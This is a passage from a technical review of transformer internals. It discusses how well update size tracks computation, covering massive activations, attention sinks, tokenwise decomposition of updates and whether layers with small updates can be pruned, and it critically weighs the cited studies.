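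The choice of distance matters as well. For GPT-OSS-120B at its medium reasoning setting, Chen and colleagues report these correlations with accuracy:

| Distance from the final layer | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of predictions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Cosine distance of states | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| KL divergence of predictions | -0.70 | 0.41 |

The poor result for cosine distance is only weak evidence for measuring predictions rather than geometry, because the comparison used the same threshold of 0.5 for all three distances. A cosine distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, which has no particular connection to a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.5. Choosing a threshold separately for each distance would make the comparison fairer. The negative value for KL divergence also shows that measuring predictions doesn't guarantee a stable result.

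A more practical test compares responses to the same question, which rules out differences between questions. Chen and colleagues generated 48 responses to each problem, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025, this scored 94.7 per cent with about half the generated tokens, against 90.0 or 92.7 per cent for a vote over all 48 (the paper gives both figures). AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain is roughly one problem, but the reduction in tokens is substantial. Oddly, the ratio worked best when calculated from only the first 50 tokens, before a model has usually done much of the reasoning. It may reflect a promising start more than the effort spent on the solution.

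The pattern also reverses when the same GPT-OSS model switches between reasoning settings. Higher settings produce better answers but lower deep-thinking ratios. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens and needs less depth for each one, and they warn against comparing ratios between models or settings.

Correctness is a poor way to validate any of these measures of effort. Within a setting, correct answers usually had higher deep-thinking ratios, and a Llama 3B model's correct answers had higher PHi loss. In MiMo-7B, however, correct answers had lower MTD. When Herrmann and colleagues paired a right and a wrong response to the same MATH problem, the one with lower MTD was right 67 per cent of the time, while the one with lower loss was right 73 per cent of the time. They suggest that some models tend to oversimplify and others to overcomplicate,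 which could explain the opposite results. But more effort can mean either careful reasoning or confusion, so neither result can confirm that a measure tracks effort. The formal-language tasks provide a better check because the experimenter knows in advance how complex each language is.

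## Do the largest updates carry the most computation?

In many pre-norm models, the largest updates occur at the first token, are nearly the same for every text, and vanish from the residual stream shortly before the final prediction. They produce massive activations, which are so extreme that they make a good test of whether a larger update means a layer is doing more computation.

### Where massive activations appear

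Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, counted a value as massive if it exceeded 100 and was at least about 1,000 times the median size. In a short sentence, one layer of Llama 2 7B has about 40,000 values, of which at most four were massive. They occur at a few fixed coordinates:

| Model | Coordinates | Positions | Largest value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
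| Llama 2 7B | 1415, 2533 | First token, first full stop or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2100, 4743 | First token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token, delimiters, words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

The coordinates seem to have no meaning of their own. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in random seed, and the three largest coordinates were different in every version.

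Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 writes them. They stay almost constant until the MLP in layer 31, the second-to-last layer, cancels them by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Qwen 3 8B, they last from layer 7 until layers 35 and 36, the last two. The layers in between usually add 100 to 1,000 times less at the coordinates of these activations, so the activations persist because no layer removes them.

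Relative update size takes unusual values at such a position. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's state has an ordinary length until layer 2 adds a vector about 3,000 long. After that, an update of length 20 has a relative size of 0.007 and can't change the stream's direction by more than about 0.4 degrees. The later update that removes the massive activations has a relative size of about 1 and a cosine with the stream of about -1.

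Not every model follows this pattern. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that massive activations in Falcon 2 11B grow in several steps across the middle layers. They found none in OLMo 2 7B. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes repeated spikes before attention layers, with plateaus between them, in models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less computation.

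### From a huge state to a constant input

Normalisation prevents these values from overwhelming the next sublayer, but it also removes almost everything else from the input. In Llama 2 7B, the two massive values at the first token average 2,557 and -1,507, and the stream has 4,096 coordinates:

1. The root mean square of the state is about 46, and nearly all of it comes from the two massive values.
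2. Dividing by 46 turns them into about 55 and -33.
3. The same division turns an ordinary value of 0.2 into 0.004. In a token whose root mean square was 0.3, that value would have become 0.7.
4. The learned gains then multiply each coordinate by a fixed number, which doesn't bring back the differences between texts.

The massive values vary a little from text to text, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Each is 5.5 per cent of its value's average, as we would expect if the two values grew and shrank in proportion. Normalisation removes any change that scales both equally, so later sublayers receive nearly the same vector every time.

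Some models begin every text with the same special marker. This first position can't attend to later ones, so at any given layer, its state is the same for every text. Even an update of length 3,000 there contains no information about the text.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in Qwen 3 4B, which has no such marker. After layer 7, the first token's state pointed in nearly the same direction for texts from different tasks, even though the texts began with different words.

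### What attention does with a constant vector

A constant vector is useful to attention because an attention head must assign its weights even when no token is relevant. The head compares a query from the current token with a key from each available token, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Most sentences contain no opening bracket for a bracket-matching head to attend to, so its weight often goes to the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink. Sink tokens tend to have short value vectors (the vectors that the head averages using its weights), so a head that attends mostly to a sink adds little to the stream.

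Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how massive activations make it easy for a head to attend mostly to a sink token. After normalisation, the sink token's state has only a few large coordinates, so the keys computed from it vary in just one or two dimensions. Training can align a head's queries with these nearly constant keys, and the sink then gets most of the attention weight unless another token scores higher.

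But sinks don't need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model and measured the largest activation, the share of attention heads with a sink, and perplexity:

| Variant | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Twice as much training text | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |
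| Extra normalisation of sublayer outputs | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

Normalising sublayer outputs made the largest activation seven times smaller and left the sinks almost unchanged. The gate removed most of both, probably because a head that can switch itself off doesn't need a sink, as Figliolia and Millidge suggested for their own gated network. The last two variants have the same perplexity although their largest activations differ by a factor of about 200, so the size of these activations is unlikely to measure useful computation.

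### What triggers the large update

The MLPs in these models can produce very large outputs because they multiply two results together:

```
MLP(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) × (W_up · x))
```

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Both factors can grow in proportion to the input, so doubling the relevant part of the input can quadruple the output.

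Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one direction in the MLP's input triggers all the massive coordinates. The output at a massive coordinate is roughly λ(s · x)², where x is the input, s is that direction, and λ is a large constant specific to the coordinate. Because the coordinates share s and differ only in λ, their values appear together and in fixed proportions.

The first token reaches that direction because it can attend only to itself. Attention at that position therefore applies the same linear map whatever tokens follow. In the seven models tested, at least 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks have a similar effect because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) also attributes first-position sinks and massive activations to this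 self-attention, which keeps out information from other tokens.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to one coordinate of the MLP's normalised input. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is coordinate 894. In one example, its value at the first token was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. They then fed the MLP random vectors. The output contained massive activations when they moved a vector's largest value to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. When the value at coordinate 894 is large enough, the output is approximately a fixed vector multiplied by the square of that value. The MLP's largest update therefore depends very little on the other 2,047 coordinates of its input.

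Mao and colleagues dispute the earlier explanation's assumption that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. They found this approximately true in only one of six models, Llama 2 7B. The two accounts still partly agree, since a single coordinate is one kind of direction and in both the output grows with the square of the trigger.

When Mao and colleagues set the trigger, coordinate 894, to -7.5 or lower at the first token, the massive activations disappeared and the sink weakened, with the token's average share of attention in the next layer falling from 0.89 to 0.46. That is still nearly half the attention, so other features must also contribute to the sink.

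### Why training makes them so large

Beyond a certain point, making these values larger hardly changes the input later sublayers receive. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) argues that their size matters mainly during training. Training works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each state would alter the loss. When many tokens attend to the first one, their gradients flow back to it. Across the models tested, the first token's gradient at the attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

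Normalisation shrinks the effect of a change when the vector is long, and Sun, Song and colleagues attributed the curse of depth to this. Here the same effect is useful, because a very long state weakens this concentrated gradient before it reaches earlier layers.

Chen, Lin and Yao tested the idea by adding another way to shrink gradients. Their method, V-scale, multiplies each value vector by r/(r + C), where r is the vector's squared length and C is a learned constant. This makes the gradients passed back through short value vectors, such as those at sinks, much smaller. They also trained a model in which the scaling affected only the gradients, not the forward pass. In both cases, the massive activations became much smaller, while the sinks remained.

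The gradient-only version is the best evidence that training pressure helps set the size of these values, because its forward calculation was the same as the baseline's. The experiments cover only Llama-like models with up to 1 billion parameters, and they don't rule out other causes.

Weight decay also affects update size. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak value in a 51-million-parameter model was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. A training setting can thus change a model's largest updates without making any input harder.

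### Removing the largest values

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed four massive activations in Llama 2 7B at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent, while zeroing four values of median size had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their averages over other texts left accuracy at 68.94 per cent. The averages preserve the size of the activations but contain nothing specific to the current text, so the model evidently needs the activations to be present but does not use them to represent the input.

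Owen and colleagues repeated both changes on a wider range of models. These are the perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | No change | Massive values set to zero | Massive values set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing massive activations with their averages was almost always harmless, but zeroing them had effects ranging from negligible to catastrophic. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would break. Models whose massive activations appear abruptly and then stay constant tended to degrade more, with exceptions. So we can't tell how important an update is from its size, even when the update is huge.

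In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) tested whether the damage comes from losing the sinks by holding the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median throughout the network. The first token's share of attention fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama 3 8B but didn't fall in GPT-2 or Pythia 410M. Yet the loss rose in all three models, from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1, while holding three random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18. The highest loss is worse than the 11.8 that would result from guessing uniformly among Llama 3's 128,256 tokens.

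The damage in GPT-2 and Pythia must therefore have come from something other than a lost sink. Li changed the coordinates at every position and layer, which also destroys any ordinary information stored there for other tokens. The test used only eight sequences and three coordinates per model, so it shows that the coordinates matter but not what each one does.

A collapse in performance after zeroing a value shows how much the trained weights rely on it, which may differ from how much computation produced it. Shi and colleagues blanked out the first token's entire input to attention in every layer after its massive activations appeared. Average accuracy for a fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B fell from 64.4 to 37.9 per cent. Accuracy reached 62.2 per cent when they fine-tuned the model with the blanking in place, so the model could learn to do without most of what it had relied on.

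Massive activations might also affect Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which multiplied the longest states in late layers by 0.1. If those states included massive activations, a value of 2,557 would become 256. Normalisation would remove this change in scale from the input to the layer that later cancels the value, so that layer would still subtract about 2,557, leaving roughly -2,300. Some of the damage they reported could come from this failed cancellation rather than from a loss of reasoning.

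### Averages that describe one token

Suppose a layer writes an update of length 3,000 at the first token of a text and updates of length 20 at the other 99. The median length is 20, but the mean is about 50, two and a half times the length at nearly every token. The mean also depends on the length of the text. It would be about 318 for 10 tokens and 23 for 1,000.

Another problem with relative size is that the result depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose that in a middle layer all 100 updates have length 20, the first token's stream has length 3,000, and the other streams have length 100. The average of the individual ratios is 0.198, but the average update length divided by the average stream length is 0.155, because the first token raises the average stream length from 100 to 129.

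An analyst should therefore calculate the ratio for each token, then report the median and spread. It also helps to report positions with massive activations separately. Dropping the first token is often not enough, since full stops and common words can have massive activations too. It is safer to find these positions by their activation values in each model. If the question concerns direction, another option is to scale all states to the same norm, as Gahtan and colleagues did for effective depth.

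The analyst should keep positions with massive activations in the model's input, because other tokens attend to them, and exclude them only from the statistics. Excluding them matters even more in a search for rare tokens that need a late layer, because the largest update at a layer that writes or removes massive activations will nearly always be at one of these positions.

Massive activations probably don't explain the drop in relative size halfway through Llama 3.1 70B, because in related models they appear near the start and disappear near the end. Their disappearance could contribute to the rise in the last few layers, depending on how the average was taken.

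### The tokenwise part of an update

Ordinary updates may also combine a large, predictable part with a smaller one that matters more. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, looked for such a split by asking how much of a layer's output can be predicted from one token's state alone:

```
h(l+1) = T(h(l)) + remainder
```

T is a tokenwise map, meaning it uses no information from other tokens. For each state, Yoo found the 64 most similar states at the same layer and fitted a linear map from them to their next states. Yoo then replaced the layer's output with the map's prediction, ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence between the original and new next-token predictions.

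The update predicted by the map T pointed in almost the same direction as the full update, while the remainder often lay more than 60 degrees away from it. The model's prediction changed more where the map's error was larger. The average rank correlation between the error and this change was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models. It was 0.61 and 0.87 in two Mamba models, which process text without attention, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that most of an update is a routine change to the token's representation, and that the computation that matters to the output is concentrated in the remainder.

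The experiment doesn't establish that last point. It removes the remainder but never the tokenwise part, so it can't show which matters more. A larger error would usually change the prediction more, whatever it consisted of. Replacing the remainder with a random vector of the same length would show whether its content matters as well as its size.

The remainder is also not always small. In a comparison of different kinds of map, the linear map's relative error ranged from 0.18 in the best-fitted group to 0.62 in the worst. In the worst group, its correlation with the change in the output was only 0.06, compared with 0.53 for small neural networks. The remainder therefore depends on the kind of map used. The average KL divergence for linear maps in this comparison was 0.0036, about the same as changing a two-way prediction from 50–50 to 54–46. Even a fairly poor approximation of one layer's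 output therefore made little difference to the predictions.

Massive activations show that the tokenwise part of an update is not always routine. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so everything a layer writes there is tokenwise by definition, including an update with a norm of 3,000. That update contains no information about the rest of the text, but removing it makes Llama 2 7B lose nearly half its accuracy.

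## Can layers with small updates be removed?

If a small update means that a layer computes little, a model should work almost as well without the layers with small updates. Engineers have often tested this prediction, because removing whole layers (depth pruning) makes a model smaller and faster without special software. Early results suggested that many layers were dispensable, but fewer seemed so when researchers tested pruned models on calculation and on writing out solutions.

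### Choosing layers by similarity

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer by how far it turns the residual stream. Their score, Block Influence (BI), is

```
BI(l) = 1 - average over tokens of cos(h(l), h(l+1))
```

The score is zero when a layer leaves the stream's direction unchanged, 0.015 when the layer rotates it by 10 degrees, and 0.060 when the layer rotates it by 20 degrees. Men and colleagues ran each model on a sample of books, deleted the layers with the lowest scores, and connected the remaining layers without retraining.

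Llama 2 7B kept 86 per cent of its average score on 13 benchmarks after nine of its 32 layers were removed. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 45.4 to 44.0 per cent. Removing ten of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers lowered its MMLU score from 55.0 to 54.7 per cent (the paper also gives 52.2). Ranking layers by relative update size worked nearly as well as ranking them by BI.

Men and colleagues attribute the high similarity to norm growth, which produces it even in a pre-norm network with random weights. So a low BI alone doesn't show that training left a layer without a function.

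Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, scored whole blocks of neighbouring layers. For a block of n layers starting at layer l, they measured the angular distance

```
d = (1/π) × arccos( cos(h(l), h(l+n)) )
```

at the last token of each text, the only one whose state depends on the entire text. They removed the block with the smallest distance, then usually repaired the model with a little further training.

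Scoring a block can give a different result from scoring its layers separately. Nine layers that would each turn the stream by 10 degrees can together turn it by about 28 degrees if their updates are at right angles to one another. Conversely, if one layer writes a vector and the next removes it, both layers have a high BI but the pair has an angular distance of zero, so removing both might be harmless even though removing only one would not be.

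Gromov and colleagues removed 45 to 55 per cent of the layers from Llama 2 models before MMLU accuracy collapsed to chance. Accuracy collapsed at about 35 per cent for Mistral 7B, 25 per cent for Phi-2 and 20 per cent for the Qwen models. After the repair training, removing the deepest layers except the last worked about as well as choosing layers by angular distance. This is only weak evidence against angular distance, since that measure usually selected deep layers too.

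### Where pruned models fail

The same Llama 2 7B that kept its MMLU score could no longer summarise news articles. Its score on XSum, a summarisation test, fell from 19.4 to 0.67. Men and colleagues suspected that small errors accumulate as a model writes, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Gromov and colleagues found a different weak point. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test, fell as soon as they removed any layers. So did accuracy on HellaSwag, which is multiple choice. But when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its score stayed fairly flat under moderate pruning. They took this as initial evidence that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge, and that writing many tokens wasn't the main problem. (The unpruned model scored only about 43 per cent on MMLU this way, against 69 per cent without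 the written reasoning.)

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU in several ways. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter when they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in score when the models had to generate an answer. The apparent importance of a layer therefore depended on the scoring method, although generation can also fail for trivial reasons, such as an answer in the wrong format.

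Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B caused especially large drops in GSM8K accuracy, exceeding 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Song and colleagues count from zero, so these are the seventh, twenty-fourth and last of 36 layers. Two of them may matter partly because they write or remove this model's massive activations, and we could learn little about reasoning from that part of the drop.

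In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruned models could regain lost performance by training on answers written by the unpruned originals. With a quarter of its layers removed according to BI, Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 91 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 per cent on tests that required it to generate text.

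Even training on solutions to GSM8K's practice questions didn't fully restore the models' accuracy on the benchmark. Pruning cut Llama's accuracy from 79.3 to 0.9 per cent, and the training brought it back to 51.5. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 89.4 to 2.1 and recovered to 65.2. Mistral 7B, which had scored 46.1 before pruning, recovered only to 11.3.

Accumulating errors can't explain all of this. Shrestha and colleagues also gave the models problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and checked only the first token of the answer. Average accuracy across three models fell from 72.5 to 29 per cent after pruning, then rose to 51.1 per cent with training. One pruned model set out a word problem correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Removing a single layer could also damage maths and coding while leaving the text fluent.

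More training may not be enough either. NVIDIA made Minitron 4B by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the resulting model on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues trained it further, but it scored only 23.9 per cent on GSM8K, about half the original model's score, and still struggled with simple arithmetic. They treat this result as only suggestive, because NVIDIA chose the layers and the training data differently.

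Layers that barely change the stream's direction can therefore be essential to arithmetic, so a low BI score is not enough to call a layer dispensable. BI may still be useful, since removing the same number of high-scoring layers might do even more damage.

### How well similarity ranks layers

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that for any small BI score, there is a transformer in which a layer with that score has a large effect on performance, so a low score alone can't guarantee that a layer is unimportant. The paper finds a real example in an OLMo model, where layer 16 makes a small change that seems to grow through the later layers.

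Across three models and ten tasks, the paper found some correlation between a layer's score and the damage from removing it, but the score was wrong about the layer's relevance in 93.8 per cent of cases. This figure may overstate the problem, because if a correct result requires the same rank out of 28 layers, placing a layer tenth instead of eleventh counts as an error. The size of the errors would be more informative than their number.

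Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Block Influence*, tried to improve BI by accounting for how the rotation affects the output. They used a Jacobian lens, a matrix averaged over many texts that estimates how a small change at one layer alters the final residual stream. They applied the matrix to the states before and after a layer, then measured the angle between the results. For comparison, they also applied the matrix to each layer's update and ranked the layers by the squared length of the result.

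These are average accuracies, in per cent, after removing the eight lowest-scoring layers from each model:

| Model | Unpruned | Angle at the layer (BI) | Angle at the output | Size at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0 | 31.3 | 50.6 | 28.8 |

Measuring the angle at the output worked best in all three models, and measuring size alone worked worst. Size alone tended to select early layers, and removing some of these badly damaged the models' performance. This is probably because the residual stream vector is short in early layers, so an update that is small in absolute terms can still change its direction a lot.

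The gain was largest in Gemma. Removing a single layer between about 20 and 28 could raise its perplexity up to twentyfold, although the states entering and leaving these layers were very similar. BI selected layers from this region for removal, while the angle at the output tended to select later ones. Lemoi and colleagues also found that Gemma's next-token predictions first become readable in these middle layers.

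They suggest that Gemma's alternation between local and global attention makes the region sensitive. Massive activations are another possible explanation. If a few huge values dominate a state, the layer's changes to the other coordinates will hardly affect the state's direction. Those changes would still be visible after applying a map that gives the huge values little weight. Comparing BI with and without the largest coordinates would test this explanation.

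None of the scores found eight layers that a model could lose without harm. Even with the best one, Qwen3-8B lost 13 percentage points.

### Little reused, but still important

Pruning removes several layers at once and usually reports only a final score. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and recorded what happened to every later layer. Write u(l) for layer l's normal update and ū(l) for its update after an earlier layer has been skipped. The effect on layer l is

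```
‖u(l) - ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖
```

A value of 0 means the later layer writes the same vector as before, and a value of 1 means the change has the same length as the original update. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all tokens and prompts. They also measured how much the skip changed the model's output probabilities.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed later layers' updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. But the late layers mattered about as much to the output as the early ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that late layers mostly work independently of one another, each refining the prediction with information already in the stream.

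To separate effects on future predictions from effects on the current one, they then skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured what changed at later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on the computations at later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top of the network. Skipping second-half layers also changed later predictions much less than skipping early layers did.

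A late layer can therefore have a small relative update and produce little that other layers use, yet still help choose the next token. For example, after "The capital of France is", a layer near the end of the network might raise the score of "Paris" above that of "Lyon", which can affect the prediction even if no later layer uses the change.

Part of the contrast between early and late layers follows from the architecture. An update at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. In an 80-layer model, there are 70 layers above layer 10 but only ten above layer 70. The last layer's update can't reach later tokens at all. But this alone would produce a gradual decline, and Csordás and colleagues found a sharp change near the middle.

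The experiment also kept the text fixed. When a model generates text, it adds each predicted token to its input, so late layers can also affect later tokens by changing which token is added. If skipping a late layer changes "192" to "364" in a calculation, the error can carry into every later line. Late layers can therefore have almost no influence on future tokens in this experiment and still be crucial when a model writes out a solution.

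Taking the maximum strengthens the evidence that late layers have little effect on later computations, since not even the most affected token changed much. But it weakens the evidence that late layers matter equally for the current prediction, because a layer could match the others at one token and have little effect at the rest. Reporting the average and the spread as well would show how often each late layer matters.

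The pattern also varies between models. It holds in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B but is weaker in the Qwen 3 family. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers barely use each other's outputs from previous tokens. They store information that later layers start combining around layer 40.

### Does relative size predict the damage?

If size is a good guide to importance, removing a layer with a larger relative update should do more harm. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested this in two small hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with mechanisms that use less computation to carry information between tokens. Qwen3.5-0.8B alternates between the two types of mechanism across its 24 layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B runs both in parallel in each of its 36 layers.

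In Qwen, Borobia and colleagues skipped whole layers. In Falcon, they removed one mechanism at a time and left the rest of the layer in place. They compared the average drop in accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, with measurements on a 512-token sample of Wikipedia text:

| Measure | Correlation with damage, Qwen | Correlation with damage, Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| Relative update size | 0.547 | 0.265 |
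| Change in the logit-lens prediction (KL divergence) | -0.070 | -0.005 |

Relative size correlated significantly with damage in both models, but KL divergence did not in either. This favours Csordás and colleagues' use of relative size over the lens-based alternative. But relative size accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in damage in Qwen and 7 per cent in Falcon. In Falcon, the measured update came from the whole layer but the removal affected only one mechanism, which probably weakened the correlation.

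The first layer may also have strengthened the correlation in Qwen. Its relative update was 1.98, whereas the two kinds of layer otherwise averaged 0.50 and 0.59. Removing the first layer also caused the second-largest drop in accuracy. With only 24 layers, one such outlier can raise a correlation substantially. Depth could also produce some of the correlation, because early layers tend to have larger relative updates and to be harder to remove. Recalculating the correlation without the first layer, and then controlling for depth, would show what relative size adds.

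The choice of tests may put KL divergence at a disadvantage. Late layers can change next-token predictions a great deal without changing which of four answers scores highest. In Falcon, removing the cheaper mechanism from the last third of the network lowered MMLU accuracy only from 56.8 to 53.8 per cent, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 40 to 16 per cent. The GSM8K samples had only 50 to 100 problems. Still, although KL divergence can't predict damage on multiple-choice tests, it might do better on tests that require generated answers.

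### Robust networks without idle layers

If removing a layer does little harm, the layer may have been idle. It may also have shared its work with others.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie proposed in 2016 that residual networks behave like ensembles of relatively shallow networks. The idea is easiest to see with two layers, A and B, that are both linear:

```
output = x + A(x) + B(x) + B(A(x))
```

The input x reaches the output by four paths: around both layers, through A alone, through B alone, and through A and then B. Removing A eliminates the two paths that pass through it and leaves the other two intact. Real layers are non-linear, so their outputs don't separate this neatly, but the same picture helps explain why the input to a residual network can still reach the output after a layer is removed.

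Counting paths through the layers may also explain why pruning so easily damages mathematical ability. If we remove ten of 32 layers at random, about 47 per cent of the paths through exactly two layers survive, but only 3 per cent of those through exactly eight. If recalling a fact can use many short paths while a calculation needs several layers in sequence, pruning should harm the calculation much more. This is only a possible explanation, because pruning methods don't choose layers at random and nobody has shown that arithmetic in these models uses such long paths.

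Lad and colleagues found that skipping middle layers or swapping neighbouring ones does little harm to a model's performance. Swapping two layers would usually do more harm if one depended on the other's output, so this supports the view that many neighbouring layers work in parallel, but it doesn't show that any of them does nothing.

Other layers may also compensate for a removed one. Suppose layer 20 normally raises the right answer's margin by 3 and layer 30 raises it by 1. If we skip layer 20, layer 30 receives a different input and might add 3 instead of 1. The margin then falls only from 4 to 3, so layer 20 appears to contribute 1 even though its direct contribution was 3.

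Some evidence suggests that layers respond in this way. Patrawala and colleagues found that changing the strength of one layer's update changes how the next layer corrects it. Borobia and colleagues found that removing six random layers multiplied perplexity by about 5,400 in their hybrid model, compared with 641,000 in an ordinary transformer of similar size. They suggest that neighbouring layers in the hybrid model partly compensate for the removed ones.

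However, the comparison is too noisy to establish compensation. Perplexity reached 204,370 in the one hybrid trial that removed the first layer, while the other four trials averaged 350. The difference between the two models could depend on how often the random trials removed a critical early layer.

Csordás and colleagues' measure can't settle this either, because it gives only the size of the change that skipping an early layer causes in a later update. That change might compensate for the missing layer, or it might spread the damage.

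Removing a layer can also exaggerate its importance. Later layers then receive states unlike those in training, and this mismatch may cause some of the damage. Even after heavy pruning, Gromov and colleagues' repair training returned next-token loss almost to its original level. Massive activations are an extreme case. Setting them to zero can ruin a model, but replacing them with their average has almost no effect.

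### Averaging over similar layers

Liu and colleagues proposed that deeper Pythia models take smaller steps because their layers average their contributions, which is a more specific version of the ensemble account. If 40 layers each supply a fortieth of an estimate, removing one leaves 97.5 per cent of it, even though all 40 were equally useful.

Liu and colleagues considered two alternatives. One is that layers build increasingly abstract features, with each new layer doing something shallower models can't. If so, simple inputs should stop changing early while complex ones continue to change. But in Pythia 410M, 99.6 per cent of tokens received fairly even updates through the middle layers. The remaining 0.4 per cent barely rotated there, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents, where massive activations often occur.

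Layers might instead follow a smooth path in small steps, so that adding layers makes each step smaller. To compare this with averaging, Liu and colleagues trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer "teacher" network. When every teacher layer was different, the part of the loss due to limited depth fell roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers. When all the teacher's layers were identical, which creates a smooth path, this part of the loss eventually fell roughly as 1/L³.

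The second result follows from the argument that gives 1/L for averaging, except that each step along a smooth path has an error proportional to 1/L² instead of 1/L. Independent errors then add up to a total proportional to 1/L^1.5, and squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/L³.

They estimated an exponent of 1.2 (± 0.3) from the Chinchilla models, which is much closer to 1 than to 3. But the smooth-path networks also had an exponent near 1 early in training, and for longer when the teacher's predictions were sharply peaked. So the exponent alone can't rule out a smooth path that the models have not yet learned to follow accurately. The weak correlation between neighbouring updates is better evidence against a smooth path. However, Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring updates often partly cancel, which doesn't fit independent averaging either.

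Liu and colleagues accept that groups of layers may have different functions. They gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the landmark's name, and restored one internal state at a time. Restoring states in two separate ranges of layers helped the model predict "Seattle". They think the earlier range retrieves information about the landmark and the later one extracts the city. Layers within each group could average their work, while the groups remain necessary.

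This combination fits the pruning results better than averaging across the whole middle of the network does. A model could lose one layer from a large group with little harm, but lose a whole ability when pruning removes most of a smaller group. Removing certain single layers sharply reduces maths performance, which suggests that some groups contain only one layer.

### Telling idle layers from shared work

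An experiment to distinguish these possibilities should compare layers at similar depths whose updates differ in relative size, so that depth can't explain the result. It would use arithmetic problems with a known number of steps and have the model generate the answers. For each layer, the experimenter would:

1. Replace the layer's update with its average over other texts, which keeps constant parts such as massive activations.
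2. Measure the damage while later layers respond normally.
3. Measure it again with the later layers' updates held at their original values. The difference between the two measurements shows how much the later layers compensate or add to the damage.
4. Repeat the test on groups of two, four and eight layers.

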